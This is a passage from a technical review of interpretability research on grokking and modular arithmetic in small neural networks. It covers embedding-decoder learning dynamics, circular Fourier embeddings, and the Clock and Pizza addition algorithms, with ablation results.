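When trained on 45 of the 55 pairs, models memorised the training data if the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings slowly. Models with fast-learning embeddings and a very slow decoder generalised, but late. The best results came when the embeddings learned moderately faster than the decoder. Models with a fast decoder and strong weight decay could not fit the training set. The grokking phase lay between the comprehension and memorisation phases, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the delay in generalising is a symptom of badly chosen settings.

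Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, later worked out a simple version of this race. Take two inputs that should produce the same output, and let r be half the distance between them. Let the decoder be a straight line with slope a. There are two ways to make the outputs equal: the points can meet (r = 0), or the decoder can become flat (a = 0). Gradient descent gives

da/dt = −2η_dec a r² and dr/dt = −η_emb a² r,

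where the η's are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. It follows that

a²/(2η_dec) − r²/η_emb

never changes during training. If it starts out positive, the points meet, which is how a parallelogram forms. If it is negative, the decoder goes flat first, the points stay apart, and the network has memorised. Which one happens depends on the starting values and on the ratio of the two learning rates. (The paper also offers a rule of thumb based on their product, but this does not follow from the formula.)

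Baek and colleagues also trained networks to recognise relations among 30 elements, such as "equal modulo 3". Test accuracy was highest for decoders of intermediate depth. Shallow decoders could not fit the training data, and deep ones could fit it without orderly embeddings.

Experiments on larger networks fit the idea of a race. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, trained MLPs on arithmetic modulo 97. When they set the embeddings' learning rate to ten times that of the other weights, the networks generalised considerably sooner on all four datasets. Much higher ratios made training unstable.

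### The transformer modulo 53

Liu and colleagues then trained a transformer on 53 tokens with 256-dimensional embeddings. It first fitted its training set without generalising at all, and neither PCA nor t-SNE revealed any structure in the embeddings during this time. When validation accuracy became perfect, the embeddings formed a circle in their first two principal components. Across 100 seeds, the effective dimension of the embeddings rose until the networks generalised and then fell steeply.

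Regularising the decoder shortened or removed the delay. Dropout switches off a random part of the network's activations at each training step. With enough dropout in the decoder, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps, without grokking. Weight decay on the decoder alone also made generalisation much faster. It had not done so in the small model, and Liu and colleagues guess that this is because the transformer's embeddings are much larger.

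They also tested whether the decoder relies on the few directions that stand out in the plot. When they kept only the embeddings' projection onto the first few principal components from the end of training, accuracy still reached 99%. This is better evidence than the plot because it measures how well the network answers.

When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the same final directions, part of the circle was already visible. They suggest that training partly uncovers structure that was there from the start. But with 256 coordinates for 53 tokens, even a random embedding has circular projections, so training may have just strengthened one of them.

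### Does the circle appear at the moment of generalisation?

The lack of visible structure in the plots during memorisation is weak evidence that none existed. Liu and colleagues note that no dimensionality reduction method is guaranteed to find structure, so they can't show that generalisation happens only when structure exists. PCA, for example, missed the circles in 575-lab's network.

Later papers disagree about whether the structure appears before or after generalisation, partly because they measure different things. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, tracked whether a network gives consistent predictions for a + b and b + a, and for (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). Test accuracy became perfect once these inconsistencies fell below a certain level. In most cases the geometry became visible only afterwards, when the embeddings had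 lost enough dimensions. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, reports that structure, including the concentration of the embeddings on a few frequencies, forms before generalisation in all 95 runs, but only 51 of those runs generalised, so the order can be checked only in those 51.

These results are compatible if the circles grow gradually among many other directions and a PCA plot shows them only once the other directions have faded. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found similarly gradual change in the last hidden layer of networks trained on modular addition, permutations and a third task. They measured how easily the classes could be separated on test examples, and found that 5 to 50% of the total improvement came before test accuracy began to rise. Test accuracy didn't reflect this progress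 because the final layer was adjusting mainly to the training examples. These figures don't describe the token embeddings directly, but they suggest that useful structure forms during memorisation.

The embeddings do change around the time of generalisation, however. In Tang and colleagues' MLPs for p = 197, the persistence of the strongest loop among the token embeddings rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35 at grokking. This measurement does not depend on how the embeddings are plotted. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) describes a similar change in hidden layers, whose effective dimension stayed high for most of training and collapsed near the transition.

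### What the assumptions leave out

The proof that parallelograms form assumes an injective decoder, which never sends different sums to the same answer. The decoder of a network that memorises does, so the proof applies only to networks that cannot memorise. The effective loss has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues derive it for a linear decoder that learns extremely slowly, but memorisation, and with it the delay before generalisation, occurs when the decoder learns fast.

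*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) starts from the opposite extreme, assuming that the decoder is always optimal for the current embeddings. Under this assumption, weight decay moves the embeddings towards solutions with smaller weights after memorisation, while the training loss stays near zero. Simulations of these dynamics reproduced both the delay in generalisation and the circular embeddings. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had also attributed the delay to the size of the weights.

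For the six reorderings of three objects, Liu and colleagues gave each element a 3 × 3 matrix and passed the product of two matrices to the decoder, so the structure was defined by equal products instead of equal sums. The time needed to form it again changed sharply when the training set contained about half of the 36 pairs. But the accuracy predicted from this structure was only a lower bound on the measured accuracy, so even in this small example the networks must have had some other way of getting held-out pairs right.

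The most serious gap concerns the circle. On a circle of frequency k, the sum of two embeddings is

E_a + E_b = 2 cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p)).

The direction of the sum of two embeddings depends on a + b, but its length depends on a − b. For example, with p = 5 and k = 1, the pairs 0 + 0, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 all equal 0 mod 5, but their embeddings sum to (2, 0), (0.62, 0) and (−1.62, 0). These points lie on one line through the centre, but they are all different, so the pairs form no parallelogram.

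The same is true for every odd prime p. No two tokens lie opposite each other, so every chord between two tokens misses the centre. No other chord shares its midpoint, so two different pairs of tokens never have the same sum. Adding more circles doesn't help, because the two pairs would need equal sums on every circle. A perfect circular embedding therefore has a representation quality index of 0, even though it can support perfect modular addition.

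Liu and colleagues partly anticipate this. In their small model of modular addition, the decoder divides the plane into slices like those of a pizza, and they suggest treating two sums as equal when they fall in the same slice. This keeps the basic idea that a held-out pair gets its answer from a training pair, but which sums count as equal now depends on the decoder, so the embeddings alone no longer predict accuracy. The index has the same problem whenever there are many coordinates. When the numbers form a perfect line in one coordinate but are random in all the others, the index is near 0, yet the network can still generalise if its decoder ignores the random coordinates. A circle does not determine how the decoder works either. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that the same circular embeddings appear in both of the algorithms proposed for these networks,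 one of which uses points inside the circle.

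## Addition modulo 113: from embedding circles to a full algorithm

Different algorithms can use the same circular embeddings, so finding out how a network adds requires analyzing its decoder. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) does this for a small transformer that adds modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues then expanded the work into a full paper that describes the algorithm, tests it by removing parts of the network, and tracks how it develops during training.

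The one-layer transformer reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produces its logits at the equals sign. Each token's embedding has 128 coordinates. Four attention heads move information from the positions of a and b to the equals sign, and an MLP with 512 neurons processes the result. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs (about 3,830) for 40,000 steps with a weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch.

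### Rotate, then compare with every answer

The later parts of the network use five of the six strong frequencies in the embeddings: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For one of these key frequencies k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the positions of a and b on the circle of frequency k.
2. Attention and the MLP combine them into the position of a + b:
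 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over the five key frequencies.

(In the paper's list of steps, the first identity has a typing error, cos(wa)cos(wa) in place of cos(wa)cos(wb). With a = 0, the misprinted version would give 1 for every b. The correct form appears later in the paper.)

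In terms of rotation, the network turns a pointer by the angle of a, then by the angle of b, and then back by the angle of c. If c is the right answer, the pointer ends up where it started and the cosine reaches its maximum, 1. Step 3 doesn't need to multiply one signal by another, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c that the network can store as weights. Step 2 is harder because it needs products of terms that depend on a with terms that depend on b, and a purely linear layer can't form those.

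Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), it later became known as the "clock" algorithm.

### Why one circle is not enough

A single frequency would be enough in principle, because cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches 1 only when c is the right answer, but some wrong answers give values extremely close to 1. For example, 50 + 70 is 7 modulo 113. The table gives the cosines for 7 and for two wrong answers, 15 and 23, which are too high by 8 and 16.

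| Frequency | c = 7 (right) | c = 15 | c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 barely separates 7 from 15, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full 113 and the two numbers are neighbours on that circle. On the circle of frequency 35 they are almost opposite each other. The answer 23 is close to 7 on both circles, and it takes frequencies 41 and 52 to pull it down. (The paper works through the same offsets but prints −0.56 where the table has −0.651.)

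With all five frequencies at equal strength, no wrong answer scores above 2.59, so the right answer leads by at least 2.41. With a single frequency, the lead would be 0.0015 whatever the frequency, because neighbouring points are the same distance apart on every circle. To put the right logit 10 above the highest wrong one, a network with one frequency would need to multiply its cosine by about 6,500, while a network with these five would need a factor of a little over 4. Weight decay penalises large weights, which is a reason to use several circles, though not these particular ones.

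### How the layers form the products

Each attention head divides its attention between a and b and adds up what it copies from the two positions in those proportions. Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

where α, β and the frequency differ between heads. This formula explains at least 97.9% of the variance in each head's attention.

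In two of the heads, the copied content also consists mainly of waves at the head's own frequency, which is 35 in one and 52 in the other. The attention share then multiplies waves by waves. If the share varies with cos(wa) − cos(wb) and the copied content contains a sine, for example, the output contains

(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)) = cos(wa)sin(wa) + cos(wb)sin(wb) − sin(w(a+b)).

The last term is the sine that step 2 requires. The first two each depend on only one of the inputs.

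The other two heads both attend at frequency 42, but in opposite ways, so their attention shares add up to almost exactly 1. Because they also copy nearly the same content, the products cancel, leaving a plain sum of the waves for a and b at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these two heads to enlarge them again.

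Attention can therefore supply products only for frequencies 35 and 52. Those for 14, 41 and 42 have to come from the MLP, whose neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output has the required form, but not how its neurons produce it. "Fully reverse engineer" is therefore too strong. In a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda concedes that the team didn't fully understand some details of even this model. The gap matters because the same kind of network can also add by averaging the two embeddings, which is a different algorithm on the same circles.

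### Evidence from the weights and activations

The strongest evidence for the algorithm comes from the second half of the network. A 113 × 512 matrix describes how the neurons affect the logits, leaving out a direct path around the MLP, which Nanda and colleagues found to be almost unnecessary. Ten directions are enough to approximate this matrix, a cosine and a sine over the answers c for each of the five key frequencies. The error in this approximation has a norm less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

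If the algorithm is right, the neurons' combined signal along each of these ten directions should be cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). A single term of this kind explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each direction. The two products in each identity also have nearly equal strengths, as the identity requires. For frequency 14, the cosine direction carries 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The signals for frequencies 42 and 52 are about one and a half times as large as those for the other three.

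Most individual neurons specialize in one frequency, though the algorithm does not require it. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with at most two sines or cosines of a single frequency multiplied together explains over 85% of the neuron's variance. Neurons for one frequency also affect the logits only at that frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons for frequency 14 contribute only to the cosine and sine of frequency 14 over the answers.

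The sum of five cosines in step 4 explains 95% of the variance of the logits. It has only five adjustable coefficients, while there are more than 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of a, b and c.

### Removing frequencies

A formula can fit a network's activity without describing what produces the network's answers, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the trained network and measured the loss again.

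| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything outside the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
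| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row shows that without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm.

Removing all the other frequencies together lowered the loss by 70%. This shows that the network doesn't need them, but the improvement means little because the loss was already so close to zero. Cutting the direct path around the MLP nearly quadruples the loss, to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, but Nanda and colleagues reasonably treat that as negligible because accuracy does not change. By the same standard, the drops in the table are little more than evidence that the removals did no harm.

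### Restricted and excluded loss

The same removals can be applied to earlier versions of the network, saved during training. For each answer c, the logits form a 113 × 113 table over a and b, and a Fourier transform in both directions splits this table into waves. Nanda and colleagues define two measures on the result:

- The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except a constant and the waves that correspond to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies. It is low if those waves are enough to give the right answers.
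- The excluded loss is the loss on the training set after removing only the key frequencies. It is high if the network depends on them for the examples it has trained on.

Removing the five frequencies, as the excluded loss does, should hardly affect a network that has memorised its answers, because a memorised table looks irregular and its waves spread over all frequencies. A network that computes its answers from those five should fail without them.

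Together, the two measures divide the training run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Gini coefficient of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls | Roughly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Rises slowly at most |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Rises sharply |

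A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. During circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves show almost nothing because the training loss is already low and the test loss is still high. Yet by the end of this period, the network depends far more on the key frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. It still gets the held-out pairs wrong because the memorised part of the network also adds noise to their logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed that noise by keeping only the key frequencies, accuracy rose during this period.

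They explain the order of events by how much weight each solution needs. A memorised solution needs more weight for each additional training example, while the Fourier solution needs the same amount however many examples there are. Once the training loss is low, weight decay favours whichever solution reaches that loss with smaller weights. This explanation fits the fall in the sum of the squared weights during circuit formation and its faster fall during cleanup. It also fits a run without weight decay, in which the network never generalised and the excluded loss never rose.

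The amount of data has the effect this account predicts. With 60% of the pairs or more, the networks generalised without a delay, and with 20% or less they did not generalise within 40,000 steps. For p = 53, where 30% is only about 840 pairs, the networks did not generalise with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. For p = 401, where 30% is over 48,000 pairs, they generalised at once. Nanda and colleagues still present the full explanation as speculation, and their measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

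### How far the timing can be trusted

The evidence that the algorithm forms before test accuracy jumps has two weaknesses. The restricted loss is calculated using key frequencies taken from the finished network. The excluded loss may not separate memorising from generalising as cleanly as its definition suggests, because a network that memorises through a distorted Fourier solution, as He and colleagues' network did, could also come to depend on a few frequencies without getting held-out pairs right. The restricted loss is the better evidence, and it was still falling during cleanup, so the circuit was well under way by step 9,400 but not finished.

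Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, largely avoid the problem of hindsight. They trained ten transformers of nearly the same design for p = 113, on 20% of the pairs and with a different training rule. They kept only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs, which requires no held-out data. The restricted logits reached 50% accuracy on held-out pairs roughly 700 steps before the full logits did, in runs of 9,300 to 14,000 steps. The order is the same as in the earlier study, but the lead is much shorter than the 8,000 steps of circuit formation. The two figures measure different things, because the 8,000 steps start when the restricted loss begins to improve, while the 700 steps start when the restricted network gets half of the held-out answers right.

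They also show how much such a lead depends on the method of measurement. At various points in training, they fitted a new output layer to the network's features, using only the training pairs. In 20 plain networks with one hidden layer, for p = 31, the new layer reached 90% on held-out pairs at step 6,500, at least 3,000 steps before any of the networks did with its own output layer. In the ten transformers, the new layer lagged behind the network by about 1,200 steps, because the method gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies when the features contained only 7 to 13. When they limited the method to the eight strongest frequencies, the new layer was ahead again.

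The weights don't have to shrink for a network to start generalising, either. He and colleagues also divide training into three stages, one of memorisation and then two of generalisation. In the first generalisation stage, the total size of the weights was still growing, while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron and the test loss dropped sharply. Weight decay became the dominant force only from about step 10,000, when it slowly pushed test accuracy towards 100%. In both studies, weight decay removes leftover frequencies as the test loss falls, but the studies differ on whether the total size of the weights shrinks at that point.

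The sparsity of the embeddings' Fourier spectrum doesn't show when the structure started to form. Nanda and colleagues' network had been building up its use of the key frequencies for thousands of steps before sparsity jumped during cleanup, so sparsity alone would wrongly suggest that the structure and the generalisation arrived together. Sparsity measures how little there is besides the main circles, so it stays low while remains of memorisation are still in the embeddings. This would also explain why one circle in 575-lab's network was clean long before the network generalised.

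### Other seeds and other training settings

Four more networks with the same design but different random seeds gave broadly the same results. Each had three or four key frequencies, and no two networks used the same set. One, for example, used 40, 44 and 53. Memorisation ended near step 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times. Without their key frequencies, the four additional networks had losses of 6.5 to 11, well above the loss from random guessing.

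Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. They conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised uses some version of the algorithm. The algorithm fits some networks less well than others. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, they found only two key frequencies, and the cosines explained just 64% of the variance of the logits.

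The most interesting exceptions are networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout instead of weight decay. When dropout switched off half of the MLP's neurons at each step, the networks reached a test accuracy above 99.95%, and cosines at five to seven frequencies explained 86 to 89% of the variance of their logits. But their embedding spectra were not sparse, with Gini coefficients between 0.20 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks with weight decay. The researchers suspect that these networks needed longer training, or that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it computes. In either case, a network trained with dropout can generalise almost perfectly without a sparse embedding spectrum.

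### Recurrent networks and diffusion models

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found the algorithm in a recurrent network without attention. The network read its tokens one at a time and carried a summary of 256 numbers from each token to the next. Trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, it used six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54), and the same six appeared in the embeddings, the summaries and the output weights. Twelve directions in the embeddings, two per circle, were enough for perfect accuracy. The final summary contained cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) with relative errors of at most 1.7%.

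Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output weights one after another:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.9% (chance) |

Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. This is consistent with the importance of each key frequency in the transformer, because Nanda and colleagues measured the loss, which rises when the right answer's lead shrinks, even if that answer still ranks first. The second-to-last row illustrates the problem of near misses. If the one remaining frequency were computed exactly, it would still rank the right answer first every time, but by such a small margin that slight errors can put a wrong answer first. Rangamani examined only trained networks, so this study provides no evidence about the three phases.

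In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used pictures instead of tokens. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to produce the picture of a + b modulo p from the pictures of a and b. For p = 23, the pictures were handwritten letters from A to W, and in the main analysis each number always had the same picture. The model first memorised the training pairs and later generalised, even though no test pair was a training pair in reverse order.

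Kim and colleagues found waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9 inside the model's attention layer. At the MLP's input, products of these waves dominated, in the combinations that the addition identities require, and the identities explained 87 to 96% of the variance. This test is a little less direct than in the transformer because an image model has no logits, so they had to estimate the relevant directions from the model's activity when it was given the correct picture.

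The periodic structure first became clear in the attention layer. The embedding layer, which in this model converts an image's pixels into a vector, did not concentrate on the four frequencies, so a Fourier spectrum of the embeddings alone would not have revealed the algorithm.

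## Addition modulo 59: one circle, more than one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The tokens form clean circles in both, but the decoders use these circles differently. Model A always gives its two inputs the same fixed attention, so it is little more than an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings. Model B is a standard transformer and learns how to divide its attention. According to the paper, Model B uses the Clock, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found for p = 113, and Model A uses a new one, the Pizza. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two models.)

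The training set contained 80% of the 3,481 pairs, and the analysis includes only networks that answered every remaining pair correctly. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay in generalisation with that much data, so these experiments show how trained networks add but provide little evidence about grokking.

### How the Clock and the Pizza add

Both algorithms start with a and b at angles wa and wb on a circle, where w = 2πk/59. The Clock uses attention to help multiply their coordinates and find the point at angle w(a+b), so all pairs with the same answer end up at the same point.

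The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two points. Draw lines from the centre of the circle to both points and to their midpoint. Both points are at distance 1 from the centre, so the line to the midpoint meets the chord between them at a right angle and cuts the angle between them in half. This gives a right-angled triangle with a longest side of 1 and an angle of w(a−b)/2 at the centre. The distance from the centre to the midpoint is therefore

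|cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

The absolute value is needed when the two angles differ by more than 180 degrees.

The midpoint lies in the direction w(a+b)/2 or exactly opposite, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, on a clock face, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all make 8. Their midpoints lie on the line from the centre to the 4, at distances of 1, 0.87 and 0.5. Modulo 59, there are 59 such lines. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

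To find the answer, the decoder has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling turns w(a+b)/2 into w(a+b), and it also makes opposite directions equal, because half a turn becomes a full turn. Absolute values are enough for this, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17. Two ReLU neurons, one with input x and one with input −x, add up to |x|, so an MLP can easily compute them. Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, the formula gives the cosine of w(a+b) times the midpoint's length, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. The decoder then compares the result with every possible answer c, as the Clock does. For one circle, the logits are

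Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

Trained networks use many more neurons per circle than this minimal version. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how these neurons work together in transformers with constant attention. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and its output weights favour answers at twice that angle. The neurons' preferred directions are spread around the circle, so the sum of their outputs approximates an integral. For a midpoint of length 1, the integral equals ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), which is proportional to the required logit.

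In the network the study examined most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. The study also trained 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output, and for 82% of the circles in these networks, all the measured errors were below 10%. A network that sums its embeddings modulo 23 doubles angles in the same way, as He and colleagues found. Each neuron in that network gives a noisy signal on its own, but the noise cancels because the neurons' angles are spread evenly.

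### Opposite points

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, so no decoder can recover the sum from the midpoint alone.

For an odd modulus, no two tokens are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59, the midpoint closest to the centre is only 0.027 from it and about 0.0014 from the line for the nearest other answer, so a small error is enough to put the midpoint in the wrong slice.

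Several circles together can solve this problem. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 3, 17 and 44. On the circle of frequency 44, numbers that differ by 2, such as 10 and 12, are almost opposite, so their midpoint is only 0.027 from the center. The distance is 0.24 on the circle of frequency 17 and 0.95 on the circle of frequency 3, so the circle of frequency 3 can supply the answer.

Model A also has three weaker circles at twice the main frequencies. Doubling an angle of 180 degrees gives a full turn, so points that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together on its partner. The partner's midpoint already points in the direction w(a+b), or the opposite one, and needs no further doubling. Its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

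−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)).

For nearly opposite points, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so the partner favours the right answer just where the main circle is weak.

Zhong and colleagues found that removing these partners from Model A after training lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In a similar network after 600 training steps, removing them lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the partners form early to compensate for the main circles' weakness and that weight decay later prunes them.

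### Three tests

The first test, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the embeddings of a and b. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to that embedding would raise the logit fastest. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A network that receives only the sum of the embeddings must score 100%, because changing either embedding has the same effect. Model A scored 99.37%. The small shortfall is probably because a direct path also carries the second embedding around the attention layer.

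Model B's score of 33.36% rules out a pure Pizza, but it is also higher than a pure Clock would give. Differentiating the Clock's formula gives a cosine of w(a−b) for each circle, which averages to zero over all pairs. The higher score suggests that Model B processes the two inputs partly as a sum.

Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the typical standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. It would be 0 if the difference determined the logit and close to 1 if it had no influence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. In an ideal Clock, the right answer always has the same logit, so both standard deviations are zero and the ratio is undefined, which means that a Clock network's score depends on how it deviates from the ideal.

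In the third test, Zhong and colleagues kept only some of the embeddings' principal components, two for each circle, and left the decoder unchanged. With a single circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8% overall and fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as expected if the model fails when the two points are nearly opposite. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. This is below the 99.7% that the network reached without its partner circles, possibly because removing those circles left other directions of the embeddings in place. Model B's accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference between a and b, and it reached 100% with three circles.

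| Measure | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Constant | Learned |
| Circularity of the embeddings | About 99.8% | About 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance of Model A's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The formulas share a factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a model that followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 75% therefore doesn't measure how much Model A uses the Clock algorithm.

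The output of a complete network can be harder to classify. In the main network of *Modular addition without black-boxes*, which also has constant attention, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance of the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. The reason is again the doubled frequencies. The Pizza's extra factor can be written as

|cos x| = 0.64 + 0.42 cos 2x + smaller terms, with x = w(a−b)/2.

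The partner circle adds a term in −cos 2x. At the right strength, this term cancels most of the dependence on a − b and leaves almost exactly the Clock formula. A network can therefore average its embeddings, as the Pizza does, and still produce logits like a Clock's.

This is a problem for classifying algorithms by their output. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza algorithm by its dependence on a − b, regardless of which circuit produces it. Gradient symmetry is better evidence of how the two embeddings enter the computation, although it doesn't show what the network does with them afterwards.

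### How attention and width shift the algorithm

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mixed constant and learned attention. An "attention rate" set the proportions, from 0 for Model A's design to 1 for Model B's. At a width of 128, networks with low rates tended towards the Pizza and those with high rates towards the Clock, with a clear transition between them.

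When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, the transition moved to higher attention rates in wider networks. They suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because the embeddings get longer while each attention share is still a single number. Learned attention makes the Clock possible but does not guarantee it. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, they found a network with full attention that met their definition of a Pizza, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

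Many networks fall between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of these use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. In one network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded.

How the inputs enter the MLP also matters. Among networks without attention, those that added the two embeddings and had an extra layer behaved most like the Pizza algorithm. Networks with a single hidden layer that received the embeddings side by side usually had very high distance irrelevance. They can use the positions of a and b separately, so they don't have to lose information about opposite points.

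### Embeddings that form lines or other curves

The comparison of attention rates covers only networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. The circularity score measures the share of each of the first four principal components that comes from its strongest single frequency, averaged over the four. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy reached that threshold. For two, three and four layers, the figures were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%.

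In some of the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or curves that resemble Lissajous figures, which a point traces when its coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the curves to how the embeddings are plotted. They examined a network for p = 91 whose principal components came in pairs with the same frequency. Plotting two components with the same frequency against each other gave a circle, while plotting two with different frequencies, such as 35 and 8, gave a Lissajous curve. The embeddings in such a network are circular, and the Lissajous curve appears because the plot takes one coordinate from each of two circles.

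They write that this answers all the open questions about non-circular embeddings, but it cannot explain the low circularity scores. The score treats each component separately, so a component with a single frequency gets the maximum score whatever is on the other axis. Networks that score below 99.5% must have components that mix frequencies or contain something other than waves.

Some of these networks probably contain circles. When circles are equally strong, PCA can mix them, as it did in 575-lab's network, and a component made of two equal waves scores only 50%. The share of networks with circular embeddings is therefore probably higher than 34.31%. But in one of the non-circular networks, the first component formed a straight line, not a single wave, when Zhong and colleagues listed the tokens in a suitable order.

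### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues also argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, remainders for divisors without common factors determine a number. Modulo 91, for instance, 10 is the only number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

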